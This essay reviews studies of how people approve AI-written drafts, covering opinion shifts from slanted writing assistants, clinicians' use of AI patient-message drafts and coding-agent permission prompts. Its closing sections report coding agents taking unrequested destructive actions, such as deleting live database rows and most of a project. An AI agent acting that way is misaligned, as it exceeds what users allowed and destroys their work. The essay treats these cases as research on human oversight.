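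The median also hides a split, as the average weight people give to advice can. Most people either kept a great deal of the AI's text or used very little. Those who kept more tended to have more experience with AI, and many of them still said they were in control of the result and had adapted the text to their own taste or voice. Their sense of control is weak evidence that the AI didn't influence them, since people in other experiments misjudged what had influenced them.

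A threat seems to have less effect without a reward. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, warned about half of 21 writers that a detection tool would scan their work. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of the AI's text, the warned writers' submissions averaged 0.95 and the others' 0.98. The sample is too small for this difference to mean much, but both groups were clearly pasting in nearly all of the AI's text.

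These writers asked for the AI's text and could request another version. A manager working through an approval queue gets a draft she didn't ask for, and her employer probably rewards her for emptying the queue. If incentives matter as much as Jo and Raghavan's results suggest, hers make her more likely to keep the draft.

### Climate scientists who kept the draft and doubled it

Experts with time and a strong interest in the result can do much more than approve a draft. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 climate scientists who used an AI to write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. The report grew from 131 sentences in the AI's draft to 288 in the final version. The final version covered the themes of 94% of the draft's sentences, but 58% of its own sentences had no counterpart in the draft.

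The 94% includes every sentence whose theme survived, even if its claim changed. For example, one sentence in the draft recommended refining a statistical method for detecting early warning signs, and the final version recommended moving beyond purely statistical methods. The researchers count this as a match, though it would have registered as a large change on a measure of shared words and might have registered as a reversal on a measure of agreement.

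The scientists also corrected two of the draft's most important claims. They contradicted its statement that there was full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and they lowered the confidence level from medium to low for the claim that human activity was responsible. In both cases the AI had made the evidence seem more settled than it was, much as the AI paragraphs in Röttger's study made people seem surer of their opinions.

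The project took the 13 scientists about 46 hours in total, or three and a half hours each, whereas an eye surgeon typically approved a draft in 21 seconds. The scientists also had a different job, which was to assess the evidence, and the draft gave them claims to dispute.

Buck and colleagues conclude that the AI draft was a starting point and did not limit the assessment. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the scientists worked hard. No second group wrote the report without AI, so we don't know which topics the scientists would have covered on their own. The AI had also proposed the outline, and 81 of the outline's 82 sentences still had a match after the scientists revised it. In a survey afterwards, four of the 13 scientists agreed that anchoring was a concern, three disagreed and six were neutral. The scientists also co-wrote the paper with staff of Google DeepMind.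 However, the AI wrote its full draft from the revised outline, so some of the sentences the scientists kept expressed their own ideas.

### Wedding vows and scientific abstracts

People may also overestimate how much their edits make an AI draft sound like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They did some of the tasks alone, and for the others they edited an AI draft based on details they had supplied.

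The researchers compared the texts using a program that recognises an author's style. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the finished texts were still closer to the AI's. On average, though, the participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed the traces of AI style, or may have noticed them and not cared. If the second explanation is right, the program measured something that doesn't matter to the writers. The tasks also differed between the two conditions, and someone's vows may not sound much like their apology, which would make the edited texts look less personal than they were. Style is a weaker test of independence than content, because a manager can adopt an agent's phrasing and still make her own decision about the refund.

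Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied whether people edit an AI's text less than a person's. They asked 297 people, most with a background in computer science, to improve the abstracts of research papers, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some participants got the published abstract and others got one written by GPT-4o. When participants didn't know the source, they changed roughly 300 characters on average in the human abstracts and about 63 fewer in the AI ones. People made fewer changes to abstracts they found more readable, and they rated the AI abstracts as more readable on average.

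Participants with doctorates, by contrast, edited the AI abstracts more. Experience may have made them less swayed by the smooth prose, or it may have made them more reluctant to change a published researcher's work. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited abstracts that began as AI text and 73% of those that began as human text, so by this measure the lighter editing of AI abstracts did no clear harm. But the participants were editing accounts of other people's research, so the drafts could not displace findings or opinions of their own.

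### Anchored, or won over by a better text

People may leave drafts alone because they are anchored to them, or because they recognise that the drafts are better than what they would write themselves. They would edit lightly in either case, so edit rates don't show which explanation is right.

Several results support the idea that people recognise quality. Röttger's writers preferred the AI's paragraph even with their own finished paragraph beside it, and readers agreed that the AI's was clearer and more informative. The eye surgeons rated drafted answers above those their colleagues had written from scratch. People also kept less of the AI's text when they had a reason to want something different, which suggests that they treated it partly as a tool.

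But quality can't explain everything they approved. Writers who objected to seeming more extreme still accepted paragraphs that had this effect, and they liked the AI's paragraphs less when the filter made those paragraphs more faithful. The surgeon who would have said two weeks did not think one week was better advice. The oncologists' drafts were richer than their own replies in most respects, but more often lacked an instruction to come in. In each case, the text was probably better overall but included a choice the person would not have made.

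The simplest explanation is that people judge a draft as a whole. If it seems good enough to send, they accept its decisions along with its wording. This need not involve anchoring in the strict sense, because the approver may never form her own estimate for the draft to influence, but the surgeon's answer to the patient still depended on which number the draft contained.

The lamp-shop manager therefore needs more than good judgment about writing. She may rightly think the agent's 90-word refusal is clearer and more courteous than the two lines she would have typed, and send it for that reason. The customer still gets nothing, even though the manager would have been just as pleased with an equally courteous draft offering $60.

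A test that changes the draft could separate the two explanations if the drafts were equally well written but argued for different decisions. None of these experiments did this. Röttger's AI models were all meant to express the writer's own view, and the doctors saw only one draft per message.

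## Experiments with writing assistants that favour one opinion

Some experiments give writers the same task but randomly choose which side of an issue their AI assistant argues for. If the writers' own opinions also differ afterwards depending on which side their assistant argued for, the AI has caused an attitude shift as well as changing their messages.

### An assistant with an opinion about social media

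The first such result came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They showed 1,506 people in the United States a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. About a third wrote without help, and the others had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. When a writer paused briefly, the assistant offered an inline suggestion, which is grey text that appears at the cursor and continues the sentence. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or type something else.

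The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to praise social media for half of the assisted writers and to criticise it for the other half. In early tests, the model's suggestions had shifted towards the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the opposite side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. In the experiment itself, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

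A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Compared with unaided writers, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good for society, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

In a survey after the task, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The researchers also expressed the differences as Cohen's d:

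d = (average of one group − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. For the posts, each sentence scored 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad and 0 otherwise. The assisted and unaided writers' averages differed by 0.29, which divided by the standard deviation of 0.58 gives a d of 0.5. For the survey answers, d was only 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average assisted person is further toward the assistant's side than 58% of unaided people, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.2 is about a quarter of the average effect in anchoring experiments.

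The opinions of the two assisted groups moved in opposite directions and ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the groups differed only in the opinion their assistant favoured.

### Writers who took their time

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote another 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in four accepted none of its suggestions, while one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post. Most, then, were not accepting whatever appeared on the screen to finish sooner, which is a risk when participants are paid.

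People who wrote faster produced more slanted posts. Among those who finished in under 160 seconds, posts differed from unaided ones by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the slower writers may also have cared more about the topic or had firmer views. This analysis covers only the posts, not the survey, so it doesn't show whether taking more time kept people's opinions from shifting.

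Few people noticed the slant. Of the people whose view the assistant shared, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. But people who disagreed with the assistant were less likely to think it had affected their argument (about 20%, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it). An approver who agrees with a draft therefore has less reason to notice that it is one-sided, while one who disagrees may notice the slant but still believe it has no effect on her.

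Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the task, because stating a view at the start might have committed them to it. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people may have remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair without a baseline, but the experiment can't show how much any individual's opinion changed.

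### Opinions measured weeks in advance

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled this gap in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, and others got inline suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, about 24 words at a time. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose harder to guess.

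According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without it. If the standard deviation of the answers was about one point, this would be a d of nearly 0.5, more than twice the shift in the social media experiment. If the answers varied more, the two results would be closer.

The list also had less influence than the inline suggestions. This suggests that people didn't change their minds only because they met a new argument, which would be a good reason. If that were the whole explanation, reading similar arguments in a list should have had a similar effect.

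What the inline suggestions added is less clear. According to the preprint's abstract, part of their influence came from people putting biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reposted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, says only that easier access to the biased information can't fully explain the influence. The published version fits the evidence better, because the list and the suggestions differed in several ways, any of which could have mattered. The list appeared once, before the writing, while the suggestions kept appearing when the writer paused and continued the writer's own sentences.

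About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own statement in the article, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, is weaker because it could describe the average of the whole group. If Dolan's version is correct, the result probably isn't explained by people who reject suggestions already being closer to the assistant's position. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the assistant's position than the unaided group did, so a shift toward it would be harder to detect.

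The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, this time GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while the opinions of people without it did not change. This extends the result to subjects on which many people have held an opinion for years. Because the assistant's leaning varied by topic, it is unlikely that it merely drew people toward one political camp.

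### Why warnings may have failed

Some participants in the second experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before they started, and others learned of the bias immediately after writing. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift.

This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Misinformation contains false claims, which people can look for and reject once they have been warned. But a slanted suggestion about fracking may be entirely true, so a reader who knows it is one-sided still has to work out what the other side would have said and how much weight to give it. She may also find the argument convincing despite knowing it is one-sided, in which case the warning would give her no reason to change her answer.

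Warnings also failed to make writers edit more in the study by Röttger and colleagues, so a notice about possible bias above an approval queue would probably do little. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better. But someone would first have to identify the biased suggestions, which is easy only for researchers who introduced the bias themselves.

### How writing turns into evaluating

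In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between a suggestion appearing and the writer finishing the text. They had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant, then immediately played each person a reconstruction of the session, pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. The interviews suggest a three-step process.

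The assistant's suggestions take the writer's attention. Participants began with their own ideas, such as a memory of making friends online during the pandemic. When they paused to plan a sentence, the assistant supplied one within a second or two. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether to accept the text, and many apply a low standard. One participant planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The eye surgeon who approved one week instead of two applied the same standard. People also accepted text because it was well written, and some took the good prose as a sign of expertise. Two said they came to trust the assistant so much that they pressed tab before reading the whole suggestion.

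Finally, the writer makes the text her own by shortening it, changing a few words or adding an example from her life. One participant accepted the assistant's general sentence about how social media connects people, then felt he should explain why he agreed with it, so he supported it with his own experience.

The assistant sometimes influenced participants even when they rejected its suggestions. Two who disagreed with it felt drawn to argue against it, which affected what they wrote about. Three found the suggestions constantly intrusive, and one of the three typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing. Even so, participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything.

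### Signs of the same process in 1,291 sessions

Bhat and colleagues looked for signs of these steps in the records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 social media experiment. Their analysis therefore helps to explain that experiment's result but does not repeat it with new people.

Assisted writers took an average of 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. They had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that the unaided writers' normal pauses would have brought up suggestions for 72 seconds if the assistant had been available to them. The difference of roughly 40 seconds is a low estimate of the time people spent evaluating suggestions, since they may also have read them during pauses they would otherwise have spent thinking.

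The suggestions also influenced the choice of topic. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished posts in that group. Overall, if a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. The odds that it appeared in the words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, multiplying the odds by four would raise this to 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to 29%.

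Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had begun, so a person who started a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The topic would then appear in both the suggestion and the writer's text because the writer chose it. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

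The lamp-shop manager may change in a similar way. She can check the refusal in front of her for problems without ever considering $60.

### From planted opinions to ordinary use

The topics, models and baseline measurements vary across the three papers, but Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all of them. A replication by other researchers would therefore be more informative than another similar experiment by the same team. It could also use newer models, which might write more convincing suggestions than GPT-3 did.

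The assistants in these experiments were deliberately given a strong slant. Most companies do not tell a writing assistant to favour one side, and without such instructions it may shift writing in a different direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of AI moved essays from arguing for or against something to a neutral position. But the AI models in Röttger's study, which wrote from information about each person's view, made writers seem more extreme. So we can't predict an ordinary assistant's influence just from knowing that it runs on a language model.

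A work agent can still have a consistent slant that nobody intended. If the lamp shop's agent always applies the 30-day limit, its drafts will favour strictness as consistently as the critical assistant's suggestions opposed social media. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that such influence may not matter much in a banal email. That is true of a message confirming a delivery date, but many routine replies also involve judgements about how much an organisation will forgive or what a patient should worry about.

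These experiments also do not show how long the shift lasts, because the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary and no larger than the usual effect of advertising, but they did not test this. They later sent participants an explanation of the experiment and a balanced overview of the arguments about social media.

Repeated use could strengthen or weaken the effect. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people became less likely to follow a deceptive AI over a series of questions, while their willingness to follow a truthful one stayed stable. The AI in that study was openly trying to persuade them. Users of a writing assistant mostly don't notice its slant, so they have less reason to become wary.

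Participants' survey answers may also reflect a wish to be consistent more than a change of mind. Someone who has just written five sentences against social media may not want to praise it a few minutes later. The hidden question in the testing survey reduces this problem but can't remove it. It seems a smaller concern that participants might guess the researchers' purpose, since only about 14% of those in the social media experiment mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

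### One-click approval and attitude shift

All of these assistants helped people write, whereas an approver receives a finished draft. Jakesch and colleagues caution that an assistant that handles whole emails might influence people differently.

A finished draft probably changes opinions less than inline suggestions do. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people persuade themselves when they support an AI's idea with their own reasons and experiences, and a manager who just clicks "send" adds neither. A draft also resembles the list of arguments, which had less influence than the inline suggestions, because it arrives complete and does not respond to what she types. She may also absorb little of it. The eye surgeons spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged, while the assisted writers spent about four minutes on a post.

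However, a draft can take over more of the work. The people in the social media experiment still wrote most of their sentences and usually had some ideas before the first suggestion appeared, whereas the manager may read the agent's refusal before she has any view of the case. If people who accepted no suggestions also shifted their opinions, the effect doesn't require typing or accepting the AI's words, and reading them may be enough. Sending the refusal also affects a real customer, unlike posting in a mock discussion, so if dissonance causes the shift, the manager should have more to justify.

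Older research on role playing compares people who come up with arguments for a position with people who only read or hear them. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* found that coming up with the arguments changed attitudes more than reading or hearing them did, but only when the issue was important. On a minor matter such as the deadline for refunds, approving a text might therefore influence the manager about as much as writing it would, though that could be very little.

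Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, come closer to comparing a finished text with partial help. Their 47 participants wrote two pieces about a short story by O. Henry. The AI gave them a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline with key points for the creative one. People's writing became more like the AI's text when they had the complete answer, but the difference between the tasks may explain this result. The researchers measured how similar the texts were, but not whether anyone's opinion of the story had changed.

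Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions had changed, though the study's finished paragraphs would suit such a test well.

One approved draft probably changes an approver's opinion less than one session of writing with a slanted assistant. Repetition is a stronger reason for concern, since a manager may approve hundreds of drafts slanted the same way. The existing experiments don't show whether many small shifts in opinion add up, because each person used the assistant only once.

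A shop with many managers could test whether AI drafts change how managers decide as well as what they send. For a month, half the managers, chosen at random, would get drafts that refuse late refunds, and the other half would get equally polite drafts that offer half the price. The shop would then remove the drafts and give everyone the same new complaints to answer. If the first group offered less, the drafts would have changed how the managers decide. A further group could write with inline suggestions that lean the same way, to show whether approving a draft in one click influences managers more or less than writing with suggestions.

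Such a shift would also be hard to detect with an ordinary test of independence. Suppose the manager starts out offering $60 for late refunds, approves refusals for a year and comes to think that refusing is right. She might then refuse the $60 whichever draft she saw, and even if the shop asked for her decision before showing her one. Her approved replies would match what she writes unaided, which would suggest that the drafts had no influence, although her unaided answer would by then have come partly from the agent.

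## Records of approvals in working systems

Clinicians who answer patients through an online portal ignore most of the AI-written drafts they receive, which suggests that approval at work is not mostly automatic. Programmers, however, approve nearly all of their coding agents' requests.

### Portals where most drafts go unused

In the summer of 2023, 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford Health Care tried AI drafts for five weeks. On average, a clinician started from the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. This average counts every clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Each person used an average of 8.6 drafts out of 59.4, so the share across all 9,621 replies that had a draft was about 14%.

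The pattern at New York University was similar. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. When clinicians saw a draft, they started with it 19.4% of the time. Their preferences indicate that they were reading the drafts. They favored shorter, more readable and more informative ones, and physicians leaned toward a neutral tone while support staff were more open to a warm one.

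Other hospitals report similar figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists one live system in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and another in which they used 17.5%. Use in the second system later rose to 35.8%, but by then nurses had joined the physicians in the trial. Clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed edits before sending.

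However, clinicians did not necessarily reject the drafts they left unused. At NYU, they could also answer through their usual reply screen, so some may never have considered the draft. Many early drafts were also poor. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, clinicians rated drafts from Epic, which supplied the software at Stanford, well below those from newer systems. These records also do not show how often clinicians caught errors in the drafts they did use. In Biro's study, physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors.

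### What 86% overlap means

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started with the AI draft in 58% of cases. When they kept much of the draft, it overlapped with the final message by 86%.

The researchers measured overlap with two scores that count matching words:

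ROUGE-1 = draft words that reappear in the final message ÷ all words in the draft

BLEU-1 = words in the final message that match the draft ÷ all words in the final message

Suppose the lamp-shop manager keeps 72 words of a 90-word draft and adds 28 of her own. ROUGE-1 is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%, and BLEU-1 is 72 ÷ 100, or 72%. ROUGE-1 therefore measures retention and can likewise miss a reversed decision. It also never falls to zero in practice, because two answers to the same message share some ordinary words. Even replies that clinicians started from a blank page had a median ROUGE-1 of 16%.

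The 86% is the median for only 227 of the 919 replies, or 25%. Clinicians started 529 replies (58%) from the draft, but the median covers only those with a BLEU-1 score of at least 10%. The 25% is much closer to the American figures than the 58% is.

The researchers treat the other 302 replies as cases where the clinician discarded nearly all of the draft, perhaps after opening it by mistake. But those replies had a median ROUGE-1 of 58%, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The share of replies that relied substantially on a draft could therefore be between 25% and 58%.

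Clinicians had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it, which ruled out the quickest kind of approval, sending it directly. The hospital had also instructed the model not to give medical advice, which probably made many drafts useless for medical questions.

### Longer reading, shorter writing

In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept much of the draft took 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for the others. Their total time was 153 seconds, compared with 157, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

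The extra 19 seconds suggest that these clinicians read the drafts, since a typical reply that began as a draft was 54 words long and would take about 14 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they used drafts for may have differed from the rest. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They gave drafts to 25 primary care physicians first and to another 27 later, and followed 70 who had none. According to the systematic review, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and wrote longer replies, but took about as long to write them.

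At NYU, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they used a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, but the time they spent reviewing or ignoring other drafts often cancelled out this saving. At Stanford, the time per reply did not change measurably.

Clinicians may value drafts for reasons other than speed. Among the 73 people at Stanford who answered surveys before and after the pilot, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. One physician in Tai-Seale's study liked the drafts' empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it", though colleagues found the same tone "overly nice". If a draft makes a tiring job easier, people have a reason to keep its text even when it saves them no time. That could also encourage them to accept the decisions in it, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

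### How much editing a draft needs

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger analysis, from July 2026, of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real physicians' replies, but they did not measure how clinicians treat drafts. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

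This kind of comparison measures how much a physician would have to change the draft to match the reply physicians actually write, not how much she would change it if she had it in front of her. A physician who approved every draft unread would make no edits, however many the drafts needed. The researchers have left measuring the time physicians actually spend editing to future work.

The two quantities would be most useful together. If 60% of a draft's words had to change to match what a physician would have written, and physicians changed 15%, the difference would be text that they accepted but would not have written. Some of it would be harmless, such as a friendlier greeting, and some would be substantive, such as the missing question about pregnancy. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the content of the replies as well as the words.

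Dartmouth's results also suggest why clinicians leave so many drafts unused. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. The team's method for adapting models to physicians' writing styles reduced the editing needed by 26%. Clinicians would probably use more of the drafts if they were better, but it would then be harder to tell from the records whether clinicians were still checking them.

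### Who corrected the clinical notes

Doctors have approved machine-written notes for much longer than they have approved AI replies. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the original study shows that the doctors who signed the notes did little of the correcting.

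Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

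| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors, or 91%. The physicians reduced the remaining 41 to 21, so they caught about half if they added no new errors. The errors that reached them were probably harder to spot, since a professional had already missed them. But the physicians had examined the patients and dictated the notes themselves, so they should have been well placed to notice a mistake.

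The transcriptionists worked from the audio, and when they couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. The physicians received the corrected text and typically signed it about a day later, so they were probably checking it against their memory of the case. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained unfilled blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A blank between question marks is easy to see, so at least some of those physicians almost certainly didn't read what they signed. Others clearly did read the notes, because physicians added information to 27% of them and deleted information from 17%.

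Some errors got through every review. One physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped the words that made it optional, but the sentence still read like a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put them back.

The 7.8% is therefore a poor guide to modern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write a note that usually only the clinician checks. Zhou and colleagues mention an Australian study in which emergency doctors edited their own speech recognition output without a transcriptionist, and their documents had 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones. Language models also write more fluently than the software of 2016, which in one note turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated". That kind of error is easier to spot than a plausible sentence about a symptom the patient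 never mentioned.

Clinicians correct substance when they edit AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified 713 edits in 200 notes from 73 clinicians. Forty per cent of the edits concerned tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% concerned tone or how certain a statement sounded. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 milligrams. But the researchers selected only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study doesn't show how often clinicians edit drafts. They also did not check the final versions against recordings, so it doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch.

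### Small approvals, many times a day

A coding agent may ask for permission every few minutes, and users rarely refuse. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users and different kinds of prompts, so the rise is weak evidence that people became less careful.

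The 97% also excludes prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can run programs and delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with prompts bypassed.

When the agent describes what it plans to do and asks for approval, the same users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, since the user may just want to refine it. But the gap suggests that people who approve nearly every command are still making decisions. They may be saving their attention for plans, where they can judge whether the agent is about to do what they wanted.

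Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

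Habituation would produce this decline, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make the late group less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing prompts with its own automated check, so a low figure helped its case. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% strongly suggests that users don't read most of the prompts they approve.

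The company also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval did not prevent these actions, though some may have gone ahead under a standing rule. The rate among all sessions must be far lower.

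### More freedom and more interruptions

As users gain experience with an agent, they turn on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

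Experienced users may stop approving each step and watch the work instead, stepping in when something looks wrong. They would then be supervising differently, not simply less. But someone who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if users paid no more attention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions.

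The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, also cautions that part of the shift may come from users learning how to change a setting they never wanted, since the product asks for approval of every action by default. People who dislike the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

### When agents damage files

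Public complaints show what can happen when these approvals fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

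They counted user review as a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge. A few reports involved both. The 80 cases are failures of approval only in a loose sense, because nobody was asked to approve the action. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

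The 31 cases are closer to the lamp-shop manager's position when her queue leaves out the customer's photo. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In another example, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user could also choose never to be asked about that editing command again. Reading such a prompt carefully may not help someone who can't tell what the command will do.

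We can't tell from these numbers how risky automatic approval is. The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic says that 25% of its interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. If other products are similar, sessions without prompts appear in the reports about as often as they occur in general use. But nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, and people who chose to bypass prompts may have blamed themselves and reported nothing. People also can't report harm they don't notice, so stolen passwords are probably underreported compared with missing files.

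### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer, and many also said they look at only one part of a request, such as the file name.

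They checked some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access to files, and most were more willing to approve requests when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where mistakes can do less damage. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it means people could approve most requests overall while still deciding carefully on the few that matter.

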